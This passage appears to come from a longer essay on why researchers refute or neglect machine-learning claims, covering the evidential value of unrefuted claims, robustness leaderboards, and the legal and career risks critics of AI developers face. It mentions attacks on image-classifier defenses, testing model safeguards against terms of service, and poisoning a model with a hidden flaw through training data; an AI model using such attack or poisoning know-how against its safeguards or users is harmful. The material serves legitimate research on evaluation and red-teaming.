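Overturn bias is somewhat weaker for famous studies, because a critic who expects to publish a confirmation can test a claim that is probably true. Pittelkow and colleagues had the impression that psychologists preferred to replicate studies so central to the field that the result would matter either way. Few people would read a confirmation of an obscure claim, so a critic who tests one depends on finding a mistake.

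### The case for visible targets

Critics who target famous claims often serve the field's needs, because more research groups usually rely on a widely read claim. In the table, too, the famous company's claim has three times the expected social value of the academic defense. A critic who switched from an easy target to a more visible one would do more good, even if they did it for the attention.

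Carlini says that every field has an influential paper, usually by somebody famous, with a serious mistake in its approach that others have copied without question. He looks for areas where he keeps asking himself why everyone is "doing this obviously wrong". One was membership inference, the task of determining whether a particular record was in a model's training data. He thought researchers were using needlessly complicated methods and the wrong measure of success, and he wrote a paper arguing for simpler methods. He reports that the field changed its practice within a few years. He also thinks timing matters, because people settle on "how things are done" early and are hard to persuade later.

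Prize committees may agree with him. He says they sometimes choose a paper to correct a misunderstanding in the community, and a committee will only do this if the misunderstanding is widespread. In these cases the work that earns credit is also socially valuable, as it was with the critiques of reinforcement learning scores and of emergent abilities.

Somebody will probably refute a widely read false claim even if the first critic doesn't, which weakens the argument. Carlini himself advises researchers to judge a contribution by how many months would have passed before someone else made it. Suppose a famous false claim wastes 10 units of the field's effort a month, and a second critic would have refuted it a month after the first. The first critic has saved 10 units. If an obscure claim wastes only 1 unit a month but would otherwise have stood for three years, refuting it saves 36 units.

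The students saw the problems in the MIT paper within two hours of finding it, when thousands of other people were also reading it. If the students had been busy that weekend, someone else might well have raised the same objections in the following week. A few independent critics are useful because one of them may be wrong, but the tenth adds very little.

### Where attention and reliance come apart

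Choosing visible targets works well as long as the claims people talk about are also the ones they depend on. The MIT claim got a lot of attention, but few people can have relied on it in the nine days before Drori withdrew it. An academic defense may also have hundreds of readers even though no deployed system uses it for protection.

Critics' preference for visible targets is more worrying when people rely on a claim that few researchers discuss. A hospital might buy an AI model partly because of an argument in its system card that the model seldom gives dangerous advice. The hospital's managers may have read only a summary, and a regulator may have accepted the argument without discussing it publicly. If the argument is wrong, patients could be harmed, but no researcher has cited it and nobody is debating it online. A critic would have to notice the passage, show that it was wrong, and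 persuade reviewers that it mattered.

Similarly, researchers can become so familiar with a result that they use it without thinking about it. One example is the OpenAI formula that turned out to be only an upper bound. People had read the formula, but researchers using a standard formula are usually thinking about their own experiments.

Attention to a claim also peaks before reliance on it does. Readers discuss it most in the days after publication, when critics can get credit for responding quickly, but other people come to base their own work or purchases on it over months or years. By the time an error would do the most harm, a critic may have trouble interesting anyone in it.

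Some people check the claims they rely on whether or not they get credit for it. At least thirteen of the psychologists in the survey wanted to verify a finding before building on it. A machine learning researcher who adopts a method has the same motive, which is strongest for the claims that matter most to his work. But if the method fails, he can stop using it without telling anyone, and the next group will have to discover the failure again. The hospital in the example also has a motive to check, but it probably lacks both the skills and access to the tests behind the argument.

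Even a critic who wanted to choose targets by social value would find it hard. Carlini admits that he fairly often noted an idea that later became important but did not pursue it because he thought it would not matter. In 2017 he considered writing a paper on planting a hidden flaw in a model through its training data, but decided it would not be interesting. Another group published the idea the same year. An expert who misjudges importance within his own subject will probably do no better at guessing which sentence of a system card a regulator has relied on.

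Pittelkow and colleagues list proposals for choosing replication targets, including a formal comparison of costs and benefits and a random draw. A random draw would give obscure claims the same chance as famous ones, but critics would spend most of their time on claims that nobody uses. A comparison of costs and benefits would need an estimate of who relies on each claim. Citations provide a rough estimate for academic papers, but nothing comparable exists for system cards, because customers and officials rarely publish which arguments persuaded them. They could help critics considerably by publishing this.

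## What does it show when nobody has refuted a claim?

Most claims in the machine learning literature have not been refuted. Critics choose targets largely for the credit they expect, so many of these claims remain unrefuted only because nobody has checked them. In other cases a critic tried to refute the claim, failed and told no one. Readers usually can't tell these cases apart, and may take the lack of a refutation as a sign that a claim is sound.

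### How much silence is worth

Let *s* be the probability that a claim is sound, judged before hearing from any critics. Let *q* be the chance that someone publicly refutes the claim if it is unsound, which is the chance that a capable critic tries, times the chance that this critic succeeds and publishes. Assume for now that critics never refute a sound claim. Sound claims then always go unrefuted, and unsound ones go unrefuted with probability 1 − *q*. By Bayes' rule,

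P(sound given silence) = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*))

Suppose there are 1,000 claims, half of them sound. If there is a 90% chance that someone capable tries to refute a claim, and a 90% chance that the attempt succeeds when the claim is unsound, *q* is 0.81. Critics refute 405 of the 500 unsound claims and miss 95, so 500 of the 595 unrefuted claims are sound, or 84%. If the chance of an attempt is only 10% and the chance of success is 50%, *q* is 0.05. Critics then miss 475 unsound claims, and only 51% of the unrefuted claims are sound, so the lack of a refutation is little evidence for a neglected claim, which had a 50% chance of being sound to begin with.

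Archaeologists face the same problem when they dig and find nothing. Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, measures the strength of such evidence by dividing the probability of finding nothing if nobody lived at the site by the probability of finding nothing if somebody did. If a search has a 10% chance of detecting an existing trace, this ratio is only 1.1, and if the chance is 80%, it is nearly 5. For the two groups of claims above, the equivalent ratios are 5.3 and 1.05.

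Archaeologists can draw conclusions from absence that fossil hunters can't. Settled people leave a lot of pottery, and excavators search a site square by square. When a 1930s excavation at the supposed site of the biblical city of Ai found no sign that anyone had lived there in the relevant period, many scholars concluded that the battle there described in the Book of Joshua had not happened. But fossils are rare and hard to find. Paleontologists thought the coelacanth, a fish missing from the fossil record for the last 66 million years, was extinct until people found living ones in the twentieth century.

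Wallach's model also allows for misleading finds, such as a stray piece of pottery at an uninhabited site, which correspond here to false refutations. If critics wrongly refute 5% of sound claims, the figure for heavily attacked claims drops only from 84% to 83%. But if critics denounce sound claims as often as unsound ones, the lack of a refutation is not evidence that a claim is sound. This is a greater risk in disputes over whether models can reason than in tests of a defense with a stated accuracy.

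### Why failed attempts leave no record

Researchers call the habit of leaving unsuccessful work unpublished the file drawer problem. *Reproducibility* (2025) gives several reasons for it: journals reject negative results, writing them up takes time from other work, few people cite them, and funders prefer positive findings. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) says the habit was rational when finding a record of someone's failure took more effort than repeating it, but argues that language models have reversed this. The paper acknowledges that each field still has to decide what a useful report of a failure looks like and how to reward researchers for writing one.

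A failed attack is particularly unattractive to write up. A critic who spends two weeks on a defense without breaking it can't tell whether the defense is sound or he missed something, and neither can reviewers. Even critics who eventually succeed often leave out their failed attempts. Tramèr and colleagues observed that earlier papers typically showed only the final attack, and suspected that this was partly why inventors found it so hard to design good attacks on their own defenses.

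Recording a single failed refutation would help most for claims that critics seldom attack. Suppose readers learn that a capable critic tried to refute the neglected claim above and failed, and that the critic had an even chance of exposing the claim if it was unsound. The probability that the claim is sound rises from 51% to 67%. For a heavily attacked claim, the same news raises the probability only from 84% to 91%, because readers could already assume that somebody had probably tried to refute it.

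Without such records, readers may not know whether critics have attacked a claim heavily or neglected it. If they think the two are equally likely and nobody has refuted the claim, their confidence in it should be about 64%. That is too low if critics have attacked the claim heavily and too high if they have neglected it.

The file drawer also makes it hard to choose a sensible value for *s*. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines the "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or replicate. Its illustrative values of 92% and 36%, which it offers as rough estimates and not as typical of all science, give a gap of 56 percentage points. A reader who took published papers at face value would start with *s* at 0.92, and one who knew the share that are true or replicate would start at 0.36. After silence about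 a neglected claim, they would be at about 92% and 37%, so their estimates depend far more on where they started than on the silence.

### Why authors seldom try hard to refute themselves

The inventors of a defense know it best, but they may not have tried hard to break it. Carlini observed that they gain nothing by succeeding, because they could not publish the result. He doesn't accuse them of deliberately testing their work badly. Designing a strong attack takes time, reviewers don't require one, and an inventor with a deadline will spend the time on something else.

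He also blames reviewers for encouraging claims that are too broad. As far as he can tell, conferences accept a defense only if its inventors claim that it works under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. He knows of good papers that made narrower claims and were never accepted. An inventor who tests a defense thoroughly and reports where it fails may therefore do worse than one who never discovers its limits.

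How thoroughly groups test their own defenses affects which defenses readers see. Suppose that 100 groups each have an idea for a defense, and that ten of the ideas are sound. Half the groups, including five with sound ideas, test thoroughly and discover 80% of their unsound ideas. The other half, also including five with sound ideas, test superficially and discover none. Every group publishes its defense unless it has broken it. The thorough groups publish 14 defenses and drop 36. The superficial groups publish all 50 of theirs, 45 of which are unsound, and so account for 78% of the published defenses. Nobody outside the thorough groups hears about the 36 ideas that failed, so others may waste months on them.

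### When several failures share a blind spot

If critics recorded their failed attempts to refute a claim, readers could combine them. Suppose three critics attack a claim independently, and each has an even chance of exposing it if it is unsound. All three would fail to expose an unsound claim one time in eight. With *s* at 0.5, three recorded failures raise the probability that the claim is sound to 89%.

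Critics who use the same tools tend to miss the same errors. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that ten papers on one dataset are not ten independent confirmations, and that laboratories using the same software may share its mistakes. The standard attacks that failed against several of the ICLR 2018 defenses all relied on the gradient, so a hundred more failed attacks of that kind would have added almost no evidence that the defenses worked.

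Suppose a quarter of unsound claims have a flaw that none of the three critics' methods can detect. Each critic must then catch two thirds of the rest to still have an even chance of catching an unsound claim. All three miss the undetectable quarter and one in 27 of the rest, or about 28% of unsound claims altogether. The probability that the claim is sound falls from 89% to 78%, and more critics with the same blind spot could never raise it above 80%. If all three critics do exactly the same thing, they count as one, and the probability is 67%.

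The starting value of 0.5 is high for image defenses. Critics broke 20 of the 22 they examined in 2018 and 2020, one only partly, which suggests an *s* of about 0.1. Those 22 were not a random sample, so the last column of the table is only a rough guide.

| What the reader knows | Chance of catching an unsound claim | P(sound) if *s* = 0.5 | P(sound) if *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence about a neglected claim | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
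| Silence about a heavily attacked claim | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Three failures by critics who did the same thing | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Three failures, with a quarter of flaws undetectable | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Three independent failures | 0.875 | 0.89 | 0.47 |

Even three good, independent attempts would leave a typical image defense slightly more likely to be unsound than sound.

### Where researchers record failures and survivals

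Machine learning seems to have no general registry of failed attacks on claims, but a few venues publish related work. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) mentions a NeurIPS workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", which presents unexpected negative results, and an older outlet that had not been very active in recent years. Another NeurIPS workshop ran a "debunking challenge" to test common beliefs in the field. The 2026 reproducibility track accepts confirmations, and NeurIPS wants authors who fail to reproduce a result to explain clearly what they tried.

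Records for particular defenses are more useful to someone deciding whether to trust one. The public list robust-ml pairs published defenses with outsiders' analyses of them. It invites new submissions, so a critic who found nothing wrong with a defense could in principle submit that analysis, but the newest defenses on the list date from 2019.

The year before their method survived the attacks on the ICLR defenses, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, invited outsiders to fool a network they had trained to read handwritten digits. Attackers could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The group at first kept the file containing the network's internal numbers secret, but published a digital fingerprint of it so that anyone could check later that they had not swapped it. They released the file in October 2017, which gave attackers full access.

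The best standard attack then left the network with 89.62% accuracy. Over nearly four years, outsiders submitted twelve more attacks that made the public list. The best of these lowered accuracy to 88.00%, fooling the network on only 162 more of the 10,000 test pictures than the standard attack had, and few defenses have such good evidence behind them.

Mądry and colleagues guaranteed a place on the list only to attacks that beat all the others, but said they might include weaker ones if the method was new. The list includes four attacks that fell short of a record set in early 2019, but it doesn't show how many people tried for a week and gave up. The evidence also covers only this network and this kind of change. Wallach makes the same point about excavations, where finding nothing in one trench does not show that the whole site was empty.

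A second model from Mądry's group, for small color photographs, has also held up well. According to robust-ml, the group claimed at ICLR 2018 that the model was 46% accurate under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists its accuracy under the best known attack as 44.04%, while four other defenses on the board have dropped below 2%. The newest leading models, which build on the same kind of training, are about 73% accurate under attack.

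RobustBench runs a standard set of automated attacks called AutoAttack on each model and also lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has reported. For most models the two numbers are identical, and the leaderboard doesn't show whether nobody tried a more specialised attack or somebody tried and did no better. When such an attack does succeed, it can lower the accuracy substantially. The accuracy of one defense from NeurIPS 2021 fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, and that of one from ICLR 2020 fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

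### What to ask about an unrefuted claim

Companies sometimes cite the lack of a reported break as proof that a product is secure. In the 1990s, many offered prizes to anyone who could break their encryption, and advertised that nobody had won. *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (Schneier, 1998) describes an earlier contest, held in the 1980s by the inventors of a cipher called FEAL. Nobody won, although cryptographers repeatedly broke the cipher by other methods. Contestants received only an encrypted file, whereas cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything except the secret key.

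How much an unrefuted claim shows therefore depends on who tried to refute it. Schneier points out that ten people who each spend 100 hours on a contest may not have done 1,000 hours of analysis, because they may all have tried the same things. They may also have been incompetent. At $125 an hour, a $10,000 prize paid for two weeks of an expert's time, and only if the expert won. He thought that trust should depend on how much analysis experts have done, and that experts analyze a system because it is interesting or widely used. When he offered $10,000 for the best criticism of his own cipher, Twofish, entrants could win with a partial result that did not break it.

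Refuting a claim depends on access as much as skill. Schneier lists several systems, including the cipher on DVDs, that cryptographers broke within months of learning how they worked, though some had been in wide use for years. They had gone unbroken mainly because few experts had bothered to take the products apart. Critics of machine learning papers can have a similar problem even when the code is public. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can break defenses for image classifiers, started with 211 sufficiently different defenses with public code but ended up with only 40 that were considered reproducible. A critic who can't get a defense to run will probably choose another target, leaving the first one unrefuted.

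*q* also depends on how the claim is worded. InstaHide claimed privacy without defining it, so *q* was close to zero however hard anyone attacked the method. *q* is also close to zero on the day a paper appears. If critics have a 30% chance each year of exposing an unsound claim, the probability that a claim is sound rises from 50% to 59% after one year without a refutation, and to 86% after five. If critics forget the claim after the first year, the probability stays near 59% however old the claim gets.

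Outsiders find it hardest to judge how hard anyone has tried to refute a claim. Carlini wrote his advice on testing defenses partly for readers who want to know whether the inventors tested enough, and he considers it most important that somebody actively attacked the defense. Hours alone are a poor measure of effort, since an expert may find in an afternoon a flaw that a beginner would miss in a month. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that a negative result means something only if the experiment was sensitive enough to detect the effect. Critics can sometimes measure an attack's sensitivity by planting flaws and counting how many it finds. Reporting that figure with a failed attack helps readers roughly estimate *q*, though the attack may still miss real flaws that differ from the planted ones.

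## What career, access and legal risks do critics of AI developers run?

A critic of an academic paper rarely risks more than wasted time and some angry email. A critic of an AI developer may work for the company, need its permission to test the model, or lack the money to answer its lawyers. The expected loss from retaliation, *r* in the earlier formula for a critic's payoff, is the chance that the company retaliates multiplied by what the critic would lose. A 2% chance of losing something worth 100 units is an expected loss of 2 units, the same as the invented figure for a famous company's claim. Even rare retaliation can therefore deter critics if they would lose a lot.

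### Google's chip-placement dispute

In the best documented dispute, Google employees questioned their own company's claim that a neural network could lay out computer chips better than people. A chip contains large blocks called macros, such as memory, and far more small components. Designers try to place the macros so that the wires stay short and don't crowd together.

In June 2021 a group led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in *Nature* that their method could arrange a chip's components in under six hours, with results at least comparable to human experts'. A network placed the macros one by one on a grid, and another program then positioned the small components. The network's training reward was higher for layouts with short wires, low density and little congestion. The group also claimed better results than RePlAce, an academic program, and simulated annealing, a method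 from the 1980s that repeatedly makes small changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. The main tests used Google's confidential chip designs, so outsiders could not repeat them.

Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager at Google with a doctorate in chip design automation, ran a team that had to judge the method's commercial potential. In his lawsuit against the company, he alleges that in the summer of 2020 his team found commercial programs competitive with it (Chatterjee, 2023, *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial*). He says that Google's researchers customised their method for each chip design but ran the commercial programs on default settings, and that they counted a commercial program's failure to finish as a loss for that program. He swore to the complaint under penalty of perjury, but it is one party's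 account.

Google's researchers describe their tests very differently. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, report a blind internal study from May 2020 in which their method beat one commercial program on 13 designs, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. In a 2021 email to Jeff Dean, who headed Google's research division and had co-written the *Nature* paper, Chatterjee discussed what may be the same study. He accepted that the method had come first on 13 of 20 designs, but said that those wins came from eight different variants. If nine runs differ only by chance and eight of them belong to one team, that team will have the best run eight times in nine. His objection would therefore matter even if all the study's numbers were accurate.

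In April 2021 Google gave Chatterjee a written warning for an unprofessional tone and for "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct" against colleagues. The warning lowered his performance rating, affected his pay and ruled out a promotion that year. He says the warning misquoted him. He and several others then wrote "Stronger Baselines", a paper in which simulated annealing beat Google's method. RePlAce produced wiring 26% better than that of Google's method, with about a hundred-thousandth of the computing.

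In March 2022, a Google committee refused to let Chatterjee and his colleagues publish their draft. Chatterjee complains that the committee's chairman reported up to Dean. Goldie and colleagues call the committee independent and quote its finding that the experiments did not support the draft's conclusions. They also say they gave the committee scripts that produced much better results for their method than the draft reported.

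Google fired Chatterjee after he said he would take the matter to its chief executive and its parent company's board. The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023) dates the firing to March 2022. His complaint gives May 23, but he had already sued by then. Reuters reported in *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* (Inquirer, 2022) that he was fired after colleagues whose work he was trying to discredit accused him of harassment. Google would not tell Reuters its reason. Goldie said that he had spread misinformation about her and Mirhoseini for years, which his lawyer denied. According to Chatterjee, Google later acknowledged in a court declaration that it had fired him for "baselessly" alleging fraud.

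Google asked the court to dismiss his whistleblower claims, arguing that the affair was "a disagreement between scientists". In July 2023 a California judge tentatively refused, reasoning that an internal personnel matter can also involve a disclosure of unlawful conduct. At that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts would support a claim if true, so the judge did not find that Google had retaliated. No court seems to have published a decision on that question.

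### What happened to the scientific question

Critics outside Google did not need its permission to continue. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published their own test in 2023. Simulated annealing and commercial software generally did better in it than Google's method. Kahng had reviewed the *Nature* paper and written a commentary introducing it, but he later retracted the commentary.

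Goldie and colleagues objected that this test had crippled their method. They compared it to testing AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go, without letting it see a game first. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they have since revised, repeated the work with these objections in mind:

| Setting | *Nature* paper | Original San Diego test | Revised test |
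|---|---|---|---|
| Training on earlier chip designs | Yes | None | Google's released network, plus their own training |
| Processes collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8, with the same batch size as Google |
| Chip technology | Under 7 nanometers | 45 and 12 nanometers | 7 nanometers added |

They also doubled the recommended number of training rounds. Simulated annealing and human designers still did better, with far less computing. But they say the benefits of training on earlier designs need further study, and they could not rerun the main *Nature* experiments because Google had not released all the data and code by November 2025.

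Goldie and colleagues reply that their public code is enough to reproduce the method. They also point out that Google used it for 10, 15 and 25 blocks in three successive generations of its AI chips. This use is good evidence that Google's engineers find the layouts useful, but it doesn't show that another method would have done worse. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results but did not get them.

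*Nature* put a warning on the paper in September 2023 while its editors investigated. A year later they removed the warning and published an addendum by the authors. Google's researchers regard this as vindication and quote *Nature* as telling them that little needed correcting. But Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, argued in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that the addendum had left every major concern unanswered.

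Goldie and colleagues soon accused Markov of presenting "Stronger Baselines" as a separate evaluation without disclosing that he had co-written it. They also complained that he had not mentioned his senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software. Readers should have known both facts, but neither affects the San Diego experiments.

Chatterjee's dismissal is little evidence of who was right on the science. He could be right that the *Nature* comparison was unfair without having had good reason to allege fraud, and he could have had a legal right to report an honest, reasonable suspicion even if he was wrong about the comparison. His case does show that an insider risks much more than an outside critic, since he needed his employer's approval both to publish and to keep his job.

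### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings (updated)* called Chatterjee's dismissal the latest in a series of high-profile departures. The best known was that of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020.

Gebru had co-written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which warned about large language models' energy use, the prejudices in their training data, and the risk that readers mistake fluent text for understanding. Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She asked who had raised the objections, set conditions for staying, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google did not meet those conditions. Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

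Dean told staff that the paper ignored relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient, and that the authors had not allowed the usual two weeks for internal review. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google often approved papers faster. Google also objected to an email Gebru had sent colleagues criticising the company's diversity efforts. Two months later it fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, and said she had moved confidential files out of the company.

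The paper appeared in March 2021 and became one of the most cited critiques of language models. Gebru founded her own research institute that December with money from several foundations. She lost her job, but her reputation grew considerably, partly because the dispute made the paper famous. A less well-known employee with the same paper might have lost the job without gaining anything.

### Contracts that forbid criticism

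A company can also discourage criticism in advance. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the share in the company that they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than their salary.

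Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. He said he expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Such a loss would outweigh almost any credit he could get for a critique.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where those terms bound both sides.

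OpenAI may never have enforced its non-disparagement agreement, but former employees could comply by saying nothing, and outsiders would not have known why. So nobody can know how many criticisms people held back while it was in force. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses, and told the people who had signed them that they were free to say so and to raise concerns about safety.

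### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics

Outsiders have signed no such agreement, but a company can still involve them in a lawsuit. In August 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) on Encode, a small nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. According to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025), one was addressed to Encode and another to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. In *OpenAI #15*, thezvi quotes Calvin recalling that a sheriff's deputy came to the door as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

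OpenAI was then defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, who objected to its plans to become a more conventional company. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had sided with Musk early on. He said OpenAI wanted to preserve evidence and learn about possible conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that using a sheriff's deputy was normal and that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin.

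Calvin objected most to OpenAI's request for all his communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. He suspected that the company was using Musk's lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Kwon says OpenAI did not oppose the bill and only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards, but *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* describes the company as having publicly fought it.

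Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Encode's funding better than for the demand for Encode's lobbying correspondence, though that correspondence could have been relevant if Musk had coordinated the lobbying. OpenAI apparently suspected that large competitors were behind some of the groups. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a watchdog group that also received a subpoena, thought this suspicion was absurd. He pointed out that his group had criticised Musk's AI company more harshly than it had criticised OpenAI.

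The subpoenas were a burden whatever OpenAI's motive was. Encode had a staff of three, and its lawyers worked for free, which Calvin estimates saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston says in *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* that insurers refused to cover The Midas Project after reading about its subpoena. A group that can't get insurance may have to stop operating even if it never hands over a document.

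These groups criticise OpenAI's policies and structure, and do not mainly publish experiments. A researcher who refutes a technical claim is less likely to become relevant to a lawsuit between billionaires. But someone who refutes a safety claim and then testifies about it or signs a court brief might face a similar demand. A university would probably provide a lawyer for a professor, while an independent researcher would have to find one.

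### Account bans and restricted releases

Critics need access to a model to test claims about it. Most frontier models run only on the developer's computers, so a researcher must open an account and accept the terms of service. Those terms usually forbid attempts to obtain harmful output or get around safeguards. Testing the safeguards requires doing some of what the terms forbid, and an automated monitoring system may be unable to distinguish the researcher from a criminal.

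Around the beginning of 2024, the artist Reid Southen and Gary Marcus showed that Midjourney, an image generator, would produce near copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney closed Southen's account, and then another that he opened to continue the tests. Its terms forbade users to infringe copyright, so the company could treat his prompts as a violation, even though he was trying to show that it was at fault for the copying.

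Researchers have proposed that AI developers offer a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith within set rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asks developers for a legal commitment that would protect researchers from lawsuits if they follow established practice for reporting security flaws, and a technical commitment that would protect their accounts. To protect accounts, companies could, for example, let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, or give banned researchers a proper appeal.

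Longpre and his colleagues are most insistent about who should judge whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that decision for their own "sole discretion", so a researcher who embarrassed either company would depend on it for a fair judgment. Companies have some reason to want this power, because criminals can also claim to be doing research. An outside arbitrator could identify false claims without leaving the decision to the company being criticized.

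In 2025 Longpre and a larger group returned to the subject in "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough". They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, and that each developer run a program to receive the reports and protect the people who send them. They also wanted a shared center to pass reports on to other developers, because a flaw in one model often exists in others.

Companies have adopted parts of the 2024 proposal. OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor to academic research on model safety around the time the proposal came out. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people to find flaws in other companies' software, published a template safe harbor for good-faith AI research. Companies have been slower to promise that they won't close researchers' accounts.

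Some programs give researchers access but restrict what they can publish. In July 2025 OpenAI invited vetted researchers to test the biological safeguards of its ChatGPT agent and offered $25,000 for breaking them completely. Participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, so the winner could not freely publish the result and would gain little of the reputation that critics usually earn.

Developers also withhold some models from most outsiders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, many of which maintain important software. It said the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that defenders needed time to repair them. In September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the strongest cyber features of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. Astra was the first model OpenAI had judged to have "Critical" cyber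 abilities, the highest level in its safety framework.

These security reasons are serious, and no one has shown that either company restricted its model to avoid criticism. But most critics can't test a restricted model to check the company's claims about its abilities. They can test the public version, which is useful for checking claims about its safeguards. For claims about the full model, they have to trust the company and the testers it has chosen.

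### Whom the law protects

Existing laws mainly protect employees, and often only when they report something illegal. Chatterjee sued under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for telling the authorities, or a superior with the power to investigate, about something the employee has reasonable cause to believe is illegal. The employee does not have to prove that a violation occurred.

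But bad research is usually legal. Chatterjee therefore argued that exaggerated results could defraud shareholders and a company that was discussing a cloud computing deal with Google worth about $120 million. If he had said only that the experiments were unfair, the section would probably not have covered him. This gives employees a reason to allege fraud instead of complaining about a weak baseline, and colleagues are much more likely to take a fraud allegation as a personal attack.

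SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, partly fills this gap. Since January 2026 it has protected certain employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. It also protects them if they report that the developer has violated SB 53. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must let these employees report anonymously internally.

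The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed such a risk would have to rely on older laws. Chatterjee's complaint about chip layouts would not have qualified either, because nobody thought a poor layout might cause a catastrophe.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report dangerous security failures or violations of the law involving AI, and they could not sign those rights away. Congress does not appear to have passed it. Federal rules already prohibit companies from impeding anyone who tries to report possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the commission to investigate whether the company's employment and exit agreements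 broke those rules.

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, provided that they learned of the violation through work. Since August 2026 it has covered reports of violations of the EU's AI Act. A researcher who finds a flaw while using a public chatbot at home normally has no work connection to the developer, so the directive does not protect them.

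American law forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software, but the US Copyright Office considers exceptions every three years. Outside researchers asked for one that would let them test generative AI for bias and other harmful output, and in October 2024 the office recommended against it. The researchers had complained mostly of account bans and terms of service. The office concluded that these came from the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exception to the law on digital locks would not change. The office did not declare the research illegal, but it gave the researchers no new protection.

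Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. The policy covers outside researchers, but it doesn't stop a company from suing them, and a study of whether a model gives biased answers may not count as security research.

| Rule | Who can use it | What it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
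| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Reports of suspected lawbreaking | In force |
| SB 53 | Some safety staff at frontier developers | Reports of catastrophic danger or violations of SB 53 | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Reports of AI security failures and violations | Apparently not passed |
| EU whistleblower directive | People who learn of a violation through work | Reports of violations of the AI Act, among others | In force |
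| Copyright exception for AI research | Outside researchers | Breaking digital locks to test AI | Copyright Office advised against it |
| Justice Department policy | Outside researchers and others | Federal charges for good-faith security research | Policy, not a statute |

All the whistleblower laws in the table concern reports made through particular channels. An employee who instead publishes a refutation at a conference, where a critic would earn the most credit, may have much less protection.

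### Retaliation and the fear of it

None of these disputes has produced a public court ruling that a developer unlawfully retaliated against a critic. The written warning to Chatterjee comes closest to direct evidence of retaliation, because Google named his accusations as a reason for punishing him. Google's defense is that the accusations were baseless and that he made them unprofessionally. Everyone agrees that OpenAI sent the subpoenas, but they disagree about why.

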